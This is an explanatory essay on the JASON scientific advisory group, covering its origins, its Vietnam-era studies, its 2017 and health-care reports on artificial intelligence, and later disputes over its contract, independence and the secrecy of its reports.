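# JASON and independent scientific panels for advising governments on AI

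## How JASON works

JASON is a group of academic scientists, most of them with security clearances, who have studied technical problems for the United States government since 1960. The members, known as Jasons, keep their university posts and spend part of each summer working for the group. They began with nuclear weapons, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. They have since examined cybersecurity, biological weapons, the ageing of the nuclear stockpile and, in a January 2017 study, artificial intelligence. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of a founding member, took the name from the Greek myth because she disliked the Pentagon's choice, Project Sunrise.

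The government already has scientists on its payroll and advisory boards in many of its agencies, but it has reasons to pay outsiders as well. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) illustrates one with a hypothetical case from JASON's sponsors, the agencies that commission and pay for its studies. An agency's director has a technology that doesn't work. The agency's own board hesitates to abandon it and recommends further research. The director suspects the board of being polite and asks JASON. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that handing the group an unworkable technology is "like throwing raw meat to a lion". Secrecy is another reason. Small, closed communities of government scientists do classified research and cannot send it out for peer review, so mistakes can survive for a long time. Outsiders with clearances can provide some of the missing review.

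Finkbeiner also describes the army's plan for a rail gun, which uses electric current to fire projectiles along a pair of metal rails. JASON found that the gun would outrange conventional artillery but that shrinking it to fit on a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon's research office cancelled the programme. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, a 2019 article from the watchdog group POGO, describes the "hafnium bomb", a proposed hand-grenade-sized weapon with the force of a small atomic bomb. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department official, paid JASON $20,000 to review the idea. The Jasons found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the funding. Both stories come from satisfied customers, though. JASON does not formally track what becomes of its studies, and most of them disappear into classified programmes.

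### Origins

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 persuaded the US government that it needed a new generation of scientists to work on defence, as an older generation had in the Second World War. In 1958 the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started Project 137, a summer programme on military problems. The project led to a plan for a permanent institute, but Wheeler and the physicist Murph Goldberger both declined to run it.

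JASON began partly as a business idea. According to *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*, a 2022 essay by Brian Balkus in Palladium, some physicists who consulted for defence contractors in the summers noticed that the contractors earned more from the work than they did, and planned to start their own company. Charles Townes, a physicist then at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that served the Pentagon, persuaded them to join IDA instead. The Pentagon's research chief approved $250,000 to start the group. The founders met at Los Alamos in December 1959, and about 20 physicists, mostly theorists, held the group's first gathering in January 1960. For its first decade, JASON worked only for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA).

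### A study from spring to autumn

A study begins in spring, when sponsors bring their questions to a meeting with the Jasons. Together they narrow each question to one that a few scientists can answer in a summer. Finkbeiner reports that a question must be specific, answerable and useful, and that the answer must rest on equations and arguments from first principles. JASON declines policy questions, and its leaders do not think it can do useful social science. In 2011 it had five to ten sponsors each summer and more requests than it could accept.

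Briefings come next, many of them classified, and the range of briefers can be wide. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966), a study of North Vietnamese supply routes, drew on briefings from the service chiefs, the CIA, the US ambassador to Laos, a geologist who had spent months on prisoner interrogations and aerial photographs, and an officer who had run road-watching teams. Even with this access, the information was unreliable, and the briefers contradicted one another on whether the trucks drove with their lights on, whether troops rode in them, and whether any supplies came by sea.

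The Jasons then work together in La Jolla, San Diego, for a summer study of about six weeks. They split into small teams and argue, and other Jasons criticise the drafts. The sponsor receives the finished report by 1 October and may then act on it, ignore it, publish it or keep it secret.

MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the government, has handled JASON's administration and security for many years. A Pentagon notice of May 2026, which appears in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, lists the duties: at least four meetings a year, all travel, classified facilities and computers, personal security administration, proposals for each sponsor's topic and delivery of the final reports. MITRE's contract was due to expire on 27 August 2026. The Pentagon planned to limit the competition for the next one to university-affiliated and federally funded research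 centres because, it said, the research had to be unbiased.

### Five questions to ask of a panel

Advisory panels differ most in who picks the members, who pays, what information the members may see, who owns the report and how fast it arrives.

JASON picks its own members. It adds two to five a year, and they stay as long as they like unless the group's leaders ask them to leave. The Pentagon chooses its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defence industry. In 2002 JASON lost DARPA as a sponsor because it refused to accept three members the agency had selected. The drawback of JASON's approach is that members tend to recruit people like themselves, so the group changes slowly. The founders invited their friends, no woman joined until 1983, and in 2011 women were a tenth of the membership. Physicists still made up about half of it in 2019.

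The size of the group is uncertain. *The Secret History of the JASONs* (Aftergood, 2006) described 36 Jasons as roughly half the membership, which implies a total of about 70. Finkbeiner put it at 30 to 40 in 2011. For 2019, POGO gives about 40 and the journal *Science* about 65, and the 2026 notice gives about 70. Some counts probably leave out the senior advisers, who are members who no longer participate fully.

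Federal agencies pay for each JASON study through an umbrella contract, a standing agreement that lets any of them order work. JASON cost about $7 million a year in 2019. Members earned $850 a day in 2004 and $1,200 according to a later report. Finkbeiner writes that industry would have paid them ten times the 2004 rate, so the fee is unlikely to influence their advice. The arrangement is vulnerable because one office can end the contract, as the Pentagon did in 2019 before another agency stepped in.

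JASON has better access to classified information than almost any other outside body. Finkbeiner describes all its members as holding top-secret clearances, and more than half of its studies are classified. The National Academy of Sciences, which also elects its own members, prefers unclassified work. Its reports can take years, while a JASON report takes about six months from first meeting to delivery.

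In exchange for that access, the sponsor owns the report, and the members who wrote it may not be free to describe or defend it. Two studies from the Vietnam War show the effects this can have.

### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam, 1966–67

In 1966 some people in and around the Pentagon were talking loosely about using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, the physicist Freeman Dyson remembered a party at which Maxwell Taylor, a retired general who advised President Johnson, wondered aloud whether it would be fun to drop a nuclear bomb now and then. Dyson and three other members of JASON decided to work out what would happen if someone used nuclear weapons there.

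*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) took three man-months of work. It covered only strikes on military targets within the theatre of war, a limit that Dyson and his colleagues said they set to avoid "political and moral judgments". The report argued mainly that nuclear weapons would have few targets, because enemy troops moved in small groups under forest cover. In one US exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over practice targets and found none of them. War games at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere had made the weapons look useful, but only because the games lasted a few days and packed large forces into intense battles.

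Blocking the supply trails looked more promising, since a large explosion flattens forest across a road. But "a tree can only be blown down once", so a trail that had been cleared could not be blocked the same way again. For illustration, the authors guessed that one man could cut ten feet of new trail a day through the fallen trunks, which means 50,000 men could clear about 95 miles a day. They expected that many men to reopen a substantial fraction of the trails within a month or two, even after a strike with several hundred 100-kiloton weapons. A fully nuclear version of the existing bombing campaign against North Vietnam would use about 3,000 weapons a year.

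American forces, by contrast, were in 14 large bases containing about 70 target areas. If the Soviet Union or China supplied guerrillas with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons and all of them reached their targets at once, US fighting capability in Vietnam would be "essentially annihilated". Even a few of these weapons would cause very heavy casualties.

The report's conclusions were very unwelcome to anyone who shared Taylor's curiosity, but Weinberg and his co-authors wrote that they were confirming a generally held opinion. They also did not come to the question with open minds. In *What is JASON?*, a commentary written after the report's release, Weinberg admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning", and that he would not have helped to write the report had he expected others. His co-author Gomer, also in *What is JASON?*, put the purpose more bluntly.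 He said it was to show that using the weapons would be "immoral folly", and to do so in military terms because moral arguments would carry little weight. Nor did the report fully observe its ban on politics, since the excerpts in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* include a judgment that the political effects of first use would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

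Weinberg called the analysis honest, and a Pentagon reader could check it because the assumptions are stated and the guess about tree-cutting is labelled as a guess. The authors' convictions affected their choice of subject, and at least one of the four would have stayed away if they had expected the opposite answer. JASON's independence from its customer does not make its members neutral.

It is unclear whether the report changed anything, and Weinberg never found out. Seymour Deitchman, an IDA analyst who worked with the Jasons in the summer of 1966, recalls in *An Insider's Account* that he heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons after that summer, and he thinks the study had the desired effect. But his interviewer pointed out that the idea came up again in February 1968, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for nuclear options to relieve the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh.

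By Deitchman's account, ARPA gave JASON a block of money each year in the 1960s, and the members chose which topics to spend it on after talking to the department. This allowed four worried physicists to start a study. Each study now needs a sponsor, and it is hard to see who would have sponsored this one.

### The electronic barrier

The same summer, a larger team studied how to stop North Vietnam from sending troops and supplies south through Laos, which the Pentagon badly wanted to do and bombing had failed to achieve. The Jasons hoped that a barrier across the routes would reduce the pressure to bomb the North.

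Deitchman and colleagues proposed building the barrier from the air. Aircraft would drop small mines, called Gravel, to target people on foot. The mines would cover an area equal to a strip 100 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide, and aircraft would keep adding more. Acoustic sensors among the mines would pick up the explosions. Patrol planes would monitor the sensors day and night and call in strike aircraft with cluster bombs. Sensors placed every mile or so along the truck roads would detect engine noise. The system would need about 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 sensors a month, and would cost about $800 million a year.

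JASON called its barrier design "as-yet imperfect", expected the North Vietnamese to find countermeasures within months, and warned that it set a technical system against "highly determined and ingenious human beings". It recommended that a task force run experiments and plan the system in detail, and that deployment follow only if the prospects still looked good after a few months. Deitchman remembers telling the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, at a meeting on Cape Cod in September 1966 that the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success. McNamara decided to go ahead anyway, without waiting for the experiments. Deitchman was recalling the figure nearly forty years later, but it is consistent with the caution in the written report.

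Accounts differ on who designed the barrier. Dyson insisted that it "wasn't ours" and credited a separate, higher-level group in Massachusetts that called itself JASON East. But the report's cover carries the words "JASON Division" and the names of well-known Jasons, including Murray Gell-Mann, Henry Kendall and William Nierenberg. Deitchman recalls sketching the scheme with five Jasons at a girls' school in Massachusetts and then working it out at the summer study in California. In the interview *Henry Kendall* (Aaserud, 1986), Kendall said that the larger Vietnam effort did not originate with JASON but that JASON members largely staffed it. The report mentions a group "working in parallel with Jason" on a physical fence along the border, which may be part of what Dyson had in mind. This evidence suggests that Jasons designed the air-supported barrier and that others contributed to the wider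 project.

In the field the sensors proved unreliable, and the air force resented taking targets from computer operators, though Marines used the sensors to direct fire during the siege of Khe Sanh in 1968. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser who worked on the barrier, had hoped it would wind down the war. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) recounts that he resigned after watching military leaders use the research for the opposite purpose. Kendall left the Pentagon's advisory group soon after because he had concluded that the government was not interested in the advice.

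Balkus views the episode more favorably. He thinks the Jasons got a hearing for unpopular findings because they kept to technical work and left the decisions to politicians. This view has some support, since JASON's studies helped convince McNamara that the bombing was futile. But the bombing continued until November 1968, a year after he announced his departure, and McNamara adopted JASON's idea for the barrier without heeding its warnings.

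The public learned of JASON's part in the war largely through the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war leaked in 1971, though campus anger had begun earlier. According to Balkus, someone set fire to one Jason's garage, someone else painted "war criminal" on the street outside another's house, and 49 members of the Columbia faculty signed a petition telling Jasons to leave either the group or the university. Scientists at Berkeley made the case against JASON in a 1972 pamphlet, Parallel Narratives' *Science Against the People*. They objected to the barrier and to famous professors keeping their academic standing while quietly helping the Pentagon with work they were "not free to answer" for.

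Several Jasons resigned. Dyson stayed, reasoning that the worse the government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. Secrecy made the attacks hard to answer, even for Jasons who had argued against escalation. The title of the 1967 nuclear report became public long before its contents, and it read like a proposal to outsiders. A Columbia student who had planned to work with Gomer in Chicago announced that he could not work with anyone who had taken part in such a study. The Pentagon did not release the text until the early 2000s, 19 years after the Nautilus Institute requested it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*.

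## The 2017 report on artificial intelligence

JASON studied artificial intelligence in the summer of 2016, a few months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The Pentagon's research and engineering office commissioned the study and approved the report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), for public release.

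The office was interested mainly in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with general cognitive abilities that can pursue long-term goals, rather than AI built for specific tasks. In its statement of work, it complained that robots coped well in structured settings but badly in open ones, and concluded that "we must develop the science base" for AGI. It asked JASON whether the breakthroughs needed for AGI had arrived, and JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." It also asked whether machines could reason and plan in open, uncertain settings. JASON saw some progress in self-driving cars, but not through AGI. When asked whether scientists understood social cognition well enough to build machines that people would trust, JASON answered simply no. The last question was whether anyone could verify that such machines would do what their owners wanted, and JASON described verification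 as "at present, immature".

The study covered only unclassified basic research. Nobody briefed the Jasons on the Pentagon's own development programmes, so their security clearances, the group's main advantage over other outside panels, made no difference. Seventeen people gave briefings over three days in June and July 2016: nine academics, seven government officials and scientists, and Peter Norvig of Google. David Han, the official sponsoring the study, arranged the briefings and so had some influence over what the panel heard. Several talks covered routes to general intelligence, but the Jasons rejected the sponsor's premise and wrote mostly about other subjects.

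### Deep learning and general intelligence

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and passes *z* through a non-linear function, commonly max(0, *z*). Without the non-linear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to one. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, measure the error *E* against the correct answers, and change each weight *w* by −η ∂*E*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step.

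Researchers had the basic ideas by the 1980s but lacked large sets of labelled examples and fast enough chips. In 2012 a network trained on graphics processors won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and the method spread quickly. The winning networks grew from 7 layers that year to 152 in 2015. Google's speech group reported that its error rate on single words fell from 23% to 8% in two years. JASON called the method's effect on several branches of AI "nothing short of revolutionary".

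The Jasons saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and used the history of games to explain why. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through moves quickly. A *New York Times* article that year predicted that a computer able to beat a human champion at Go, by contrast, would be a sign of something close to real intelligence. AlphaGo later beat a human champion with neural networks, a large search through possible moves and learning by trial and error, but without a breakthrough in general cognition. In the Jasons' view, people keep mistaking hard tasks for tests of general intelligence, and choose a new test each time a machine succeeds.

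In one passage, however, JASON considered a photograph of a street accordionist and a passer-by, and whether a machine could discuss if the passer-by will put money in the musician's tip bag. No machine in 2016 could do this, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could, given enough data on human activities, and saw "no clear, bright line" between such abilities and existing ones. JASON did not account for this possibility in its recommendations on AGI.

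JASON also objected to the word "autonomy", which can mean either free will or the ability to follow complicated rules in response to sensors. Existing military systems, American and foreign, had only the second kind. Examples included the Sea Hunter, a 130-foot unmanned vessel for tracking submarines, and a South Korean sentry robot that can ask for a password and shoot anyone who gets it wrong. JASON wrote that such machines were "not even a small step" towards setting their own goals, and that the term "autonomous weapons" might confuse the public. The distinction is sound, but machines that only follow rules can still be dangerous.

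### The missing "ilities"

JASON's more serious worry was about what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and debug-ability. It used a scheme from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who described engineering fields as moving from craft to commercial production and then to professional engineering, which is backed by science. JASON placed deep learning early in the second stage and suspected that it might have trouble reaching the third.

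Engineers can check the code that runs a neural network as they would any other software, but the network's millions or billions of weights are harder to check. Their values depend on the training data, the order of that data, and the training method. Two networks trained for the same job can therefore disagree on rare cases, and nobody can find out why by reading the weights.

JASON illustrated the problem with a 2015 experiment on a photograph of a panda. A network identified the animal correctly with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then calculated which small pixel changes would push the network most directly towards the answer "gibbon", and added them at a strength of 0.007. The picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, so testers can try only a tiny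 fraction of the possible images, and some pockets of misclassified images will always remain. Such errors are tolerable on a shopping website but may not be in a weapon.

The Jasons suggested making the network one component of a larger system, with other parts supervising it. They also wanted testers to go beyond the stated requirements and look for failures outside the expected conditions, because some errors are much worse than others and developers rarely anticipate all the bad ones.

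### Existential risk

JASON had much less patience with the fear that AI might destroy humanity. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had both issued such warnings, and the sponsor's fourth question mentioned an open letter they had both signed. JASON replied that the claimed threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, and that they came from dire predictions about AGI, one small area of research.

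The evidence for this was thin, and JASON could fairly have said that the experts were divided. It cited no survey of computer scientists. It quoted a Stanford-based panel of AI researchers who had found no cause for concern about an *imminent* threat, which is compatible with worrying about a later one. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had briefed JASON in July 2016 on the prospects for general intelligence, disagreed in public. That November, Dafoe and Russell (2016) took issue with the AI researcher Oren Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni replied that scientists should judge such risks on data. A Harvard study the next year, reported by The Washington Times (2017), called an existential threat from general AI "speculative but plausible".

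### Recommendations and reception

JASON made six recommendations. The Pentagon should:

- follow and fund basic research across the fastest-moving areas of AI, including but not limited to deep learning;
- help to turn AI into a proper engineering discipline, with a focus on the "ilities";
- keep its AGI portfolio "modest" and put significant support into AI that augments people;
- save and label its own operational data for research;
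- give researchers shared data sets and access to large clusters of graphics processors;
- look for uses of AI in small embedded devices, and consider paying for special chips to run it.

Steven Aftergood, who follows government secrecy, described the study in *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success*, published in Secrecy News on 11 January 2017. He went somewhat further than the Jasons had, writing that sentient machines might always remain fictional. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, also went further, presenting a judgment about the current state of research as a prediction.

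Max Tegmark, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity, told Motherboard that he agreed existential threats were unlikely in the near term. But he called autonomous weapons a "crucial" issue and wanted a treaty to prevent an arms race, because he thought such weapons would eventually reach terrorists. His concern did not depend on AGI, so JASON's distinction between the two kinds of autonomy did not address it.

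The Defense Department told Motherboard that it used JASON's technical insights to complement its own assessments, and that it read and carefully considered every report when deciding what research to fund. It did not say which of the six recommendations it would follow. Aftergood called JASON reports "purely advisory" but often influential, and thought officials valued them as a reality check. The Pentagon's unclassified AI spending rose from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $927 million in fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). The increase is consistent with JASON's advice, but the whole field was attracting money at the time.

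### How the claims have held up

JASON's judgment that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to defence has held up worst. By 2026 the Pentagon had orders to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found AI playing a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites press reports that the military used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, in the raid to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro and in the campaign against Iran. Whether such a model meets JASON's definition of AGI is debatable, but it is certainly not the task-specific AI that the Jasons expected the military to use. They better anticipated what the military would use AI for, since decision support is a form of the human augmentation they recommended.

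Much of this is hindsight. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service still reported that experts generally agreed human-level AI was many decades away. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 study from the defence research organisation CNA, Ilachinski put AGI "at best, decades off" and warned that deep learning might already have reached diminishing returns.

However, some of the clues were in JASON's own text. The Jasons explained how to train a network on language by feeding it sentences one word at a time and asking for the next word, and they mentioned translation and question answering as uses. Today's language models learn from the same task on a vastly larger scale. The text already contains the right answers, so this training avoids the need for labeled data, which JASON considered perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning. The Jasons also placed AGI within knowledge representation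 and reasoning, a separate branch of AI, but the general-purpose models came out of deep learning. Although the Jasons could not have known in 2016 how far the method would go, they could have been less sure that it would affect AGI "only modestly", especially as most experts had expected computers to take another 15 to 20 years to master Go, according to Ilachinski.

JASON's record on verification is better. It called verification a "potential roadblock" and gave it a whole chapter, though it did not quite rank it first among the obstacles. JASON did not need foresight to identify the problem, because the panda experiment had already appeared. CNA (2017) independently listed the unpredictability of autonomous systems as one of four gaps, along with problems in how the Pentagon buys technology. In 2020 Ilachinski still described panda-type attacks as unsolved, and noted that a program with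 superhuman skill at Go could flounder if someone added a single row to the board.

The verification problem remains unsolved. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system kills anyone, with exceptions for urgent defence. Such a rule would make little sense if engineers could show in advance that the machine would choose correctly. If the press reports about Venezuela and Iran are right, commanders used AI in operations without waiting for a solution, contrary to the forecast. The lack of verification has probably held back machines that act by themselves more than models that advise people, because people can ignore a bad answer.

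JASON forecast in January 2017 that self-driving military ground vehicles would take "at least a decade of challenging work", which means January 2027 at the earliest. The forecast looks sound so far. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in August 2026 that expanding the military's use of AI could prove harder in physical autonomous systems than in analysis, even as cheap semi-autonomous drones were changing the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. This supports JASON's forecast only indirectly, because it concerns physical systems in general rather than ground vehicles. JASON's reasons were specific to roads: snow, old lane markings, careless children and windblown rubbish bins. Even a convoy with a human driver only in the lead vehicle would have to cope with a traffic light changing before all the vehicles had passed.

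The 2017 report contradicts itself on self-driving vehicles. In the summary, JASON wrote that deep learning had made them practical and that policy now limited them more than technology did. Fifty pages later, JASON described their performance as "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments". An official who read only the summary would have been misled, and evidence of the technology's limits was already available. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot had failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash killed the driver.

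### Was there an expertise gap?

About half of JASON's members are physicists, so an obvious criticism is that the group did not know enough about AI. This is difficult to test because the report lists no authors and JASON does not publish its membership.

The text gives mixed evidence of how well JASON knew the field. The explanation of deep learning draws heavily on two textbooks, and the definition of AGI comes from Wikipedia. JASON also wrote that the error rate for computer captioning of images had fallen from 25% to about 3%, better than people. Those numbers look like results from the ImageNet contest, in which programs only had to label images, a much easier task than describing them. But the chapter on hardware covers memory, numerical precision and the pruning of unneeded connections in enough detail to suggest that at least one author knew the subject well.

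There is better evidence that JASON heard too little from industry. A defence study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory in January 2019 cited an estimate that companies spent about $30 billion a year on AI research, and found that six companies dominated this research in the United States. That is more than thirty times what the Pentagon spent on unclassified AI in fiscal 2020. JASON itself found that more and more of the leading research could be done only by large organisations with big data sets and many processors. Yet only one of its seventeen briefers came from such a company. The Jasons could report nothing about one new chip for neural networks except that it was ten times as efficient as "some undisclosed alternative".

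Other studies of the period consulted more widely. The White House held five public workshops for its 2016 report on AI and received 161 responses to a request for information. The RAND Corporation's assessment of the Pentagon's AI work, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020), drew on interviews with commercial experts as well as academics.

More company briefers probably wouldn't have changed JASON's view of AGI by much. Companies published a good deal of their research in 2016, and JASON cited papers from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. People who followed the field closely also continued for years to believe that general AI was decades away. With more time with engineers, the Jasons might have corrected the claim about self-driving cars, and they would have learned more about chips. The lack of contact would matter more now, because much of what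 an outside panel needs to know about advanced models is inside the companies.

### The health-care study

JASON studied AI again within a year, this time for the Department of Health and Human Services. Aftergood (2018), in *JASON*, described the report, dated December 2017. The group found that AI was "beginning to play a growing role" in changes to health care, and that programs for detecting skin cancer already performed about as well as dermatologists. It imagined people using their phones every week to check themselves for signs of cancer or heart disease.

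Data was the main constraint in both studies, but the problems differed. The Pentagon could save and label records from its own operations, while medical AI needed patients' private records. JASON pointed to a ten-year, $1.5 billion federal project to collect data from at least a million volunteers. The project's organisers had accepted from the start that removing names could not guarantee privacy. JASON also warned that questionable health apps, websites and companies had already appeared, a warning that academics on a government contract could give more comfortably than a firm selling an app.

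## The disputes over JASON's independence and secrecy

JASON can refuse a sponsor's wishes, but it needs a government contract to hold a summer study. Pentagon offices have ended that contract twice, in 2002 after a dispute over membership and in 2019 with little explanation.

### DARPA's three candidates

In late 2001, DARPA, which had held JASON's contract for many years, insisted that the group admit two executives from Silicon Valley technology companies and an engineer. According to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002), JASON replied that the three did not meet its membership standards. DARPA officials said the group was too focused on physics and cancelled the contract.

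The complaint about physics had some merit. Two Silicon Valley executives might have supplied some of the commercial knowledge that JASON still lacked when it studied AI in 2016. But a sponsor that can place its own nominees on a panel gains influence over the panel's advice, both to itself and to every other agency.

The short break ended on 10 May 2002, when JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, to run until the end of the year. JASON had kept control of its membership, but only because another office was willing to fund it. Steven Koonin, the group's chairman, said it had about 15 studies to do, half of them classified.

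### The 2019 cancellation

Seventeen years later, the Pentagon's research and engineering office dropped JASON. The group's five-year umbrella contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. The office had opened a competition for the next contract in November and planned to name the winner in mid-March. Instead, it cancelled the competition on 28 March and offered to pay for a single study, which left other agencies no way to order their own. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) attributes this account to an official who did not know the reason for the cancellation. The research office refused to discuss it. Representative Jim Cooper made the news public on 9 April at a hearing on nuclear weapons.

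Pentagon spokesperson Heather Babb later said that the department needed "only one study, rather than multiple studies", and that cancelling made "the most economic sense" (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). The economic argument is hard to follow. An umbrella contract does not oblige anyone to buy studies, so the Pentagon could have renewed it, ordered one study and left other agencies to pay for their own. The sums were also small. POGO calculated that the Pentagon spent as much in about six minutes as JASON cost in a year.

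Aftergood speculated to Physics World that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part, though he had no direct evidence. He saw a wider trend against independent advice, since the Navy had also just ended its 73-year-old research advisory committee. JASON's chair, Russell Hemley, declined to blame politics.

On 25 April the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear warheads, offered JASON a temporary contract to run for eight months from 1 June. The NNSA had three JASON studies planned or under way, on the ageing of plutonium, the detection of nuclear explosions and cybersecurity, and said that a gap between contracts could harm them. The deal was worth $5 million, according to Defense Daily.

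On 3 May, members of both parties in the House and Senate warned the acting defence secretary that the decision would deprive agencies of "sober and sound advice" on complex threats, in a letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The members asked for a permanent home for JASON, either in the NNSA or in a Pentagon office that wanted it, and noted that Congress also relied on its advice. The annual defence act, signed on 20 December 2019, ordered the Pentagon to restore the umbrella contract with MITRE. It also required the NNSA to have JASON assess the W87-1, a planned warhead for land-based missiles. In January 2020 the NNSA extended its own contract for up to a year while the Pentagon complied.

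### One contract for many sponsors

The Pentagon signed the new umbrella contract in February 2021, nearly two years after the cancellation. MITRE was the only bidder. According to the award notice, which Defense Daily reprinted, the contract had a maximum value of $46,980,753 and committed no money at signing. Agencies spend money only when they place a task order, which works as a small contract for one study or a period of management.

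The umbrella contract lets an agency hire JASON without negotiating a contract from scratch, but it also makes every agency depend on the office that holds it. If the contract lapses, a sponsor with money and an urgent question has no way to place an order. In 2019 one office cancelled the contract even though JASON was working for several agencies and the National Science Foundation had just asked about a study of security risks from overseas researchers. Having many sponsors makes JASON less dependent on any one customer, but the office that holds the contract need not value JASON's work or consult the other sponsors before cancelling.

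The same weakness returned in 2026. The Pentagon extended the period for placing orders from 31 March to 27 August. On 10 March it also gave notice that it had to raise the contract's ceiling, but it didn't state a new figure (GovContractFinder, *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program*, 2026). (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) HigherGov lists awards of $52.3 million under the contract, so orders had by then exceeded the original ceiling.

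In May the Pentagon began looking for the next organisation to manage JASON and asked for replies by 4 June, twelve weeks before the contract expired. It had allowed more than four months for the competition it abandoned in 2019.

There appears to be no public announcement of a successor contract or another extension as of early December 2026. JASON has probably not closed, because a separate order for its management, worth up to $7.0 million, runs from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026). Work on an existing order can normally continue after an umbrella contract expires, but new orders normally cannot begin. Unless the Pentagon has replaced the contract without publicity, agencies have no ordinary way to commission studies for summer 2027, and the money for management will run out just before the spring meeting where they would usually bring their questions.

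### Reports the public cannot read

The sponsor decides whether anyone else may read a JASON report. The argument for keeping even unclassified reports private is that officials will avoid asking for blunt criticism, and advisers may soften it, if they expect it to appear in the newspapers. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government documents, but it accommodates this concern through its "deliberative process" exemption, which lets agencies withhold advice they received while making a decision.

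The Agriculture Department cited that exemption when it refused to release *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*, an unclassified 2016 JASON report. The refusal was under appeal when Aftergood wrote about it in April 2019. The following month, DARPA rejected an appeal for *Counterspace*, another unclassified report from 2016. According to FAS, DARPA cited the same exemption and added that the report contained information subject to arms export controls.

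The export-control argument is understandable for a report on threats to satellites, but withholding the crop report is harder to defend. Methods of estimating a harvest are largely technical, and courts generally expect agencies to release facts that they can separate from advice. Agricultural scientists could have checked the methods and perhaps improved them. The report may have contained sharp criticism of the department's own statisticians, but that would be a better reason to remove some passages than to withhold the whole text.

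The exemption is also optional. The Pentagon published the 2017 AI study even though JASON had called the sponsoring office's interest in general intelligence largely misplaced, and the office suffered no obvious harm. Because sponsors choose what to publish, anyone who judges JASON by its public reports sees a selected sample, which may omit the findings that most embarrassed sponsors and JASON's own worst mistakes.

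The late release of JASON's study of "Havana syndrome" kept its findings from the public for almost three years. American diplomats in Cuba had reported strange noises followed by dizziness, headaches and other symptoms, and the State Department asked JASON to investigate. JASON's report, finished in November 2018, concluded that most of the recorded noises probably came from insects, most likely the Indies short-tailed cricket, and that no single source of energy could plausibly explain both the recordings and the symptoms. The National Academies studied the illnesses separately for the State Department, and their December 2020 report called pulsed radio-frequency energy the most plausible explanation for the most distinctive symptoms. JASON's report became public only in September 2021, when BuzzFeed News obtained a redacted copy through a FOIA request.

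The two panels addressed slightly different questions, with JASON concentrating on the recordings and the Academies on the patients. But their findings pointed in different directions, and for more than nine months the public could read only the Academies' report. The cricket explanation did become public in January 2019, when two biologists, Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Z, independently matched a recording published by the Associated Press to the species JASON had identified. They had less material than JASON, however, and nobody outside government could test JASON's broader argument against an energy weapon while the Academies' opposing view was in the news.

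### What the advisory committee law requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to control how outsiders advise the executive branch. With a few exceptions, the law applies to any group that the president or an agency "establishes" or "utilizes" to obtain advice. Such a committee needs a charter before it can meet. Its membership must be fairly balanced in points of view, and the agency must guard against undue influence from special interests and from whoever appoints the members. The committee must announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available, although it can close sessions on classified matters.

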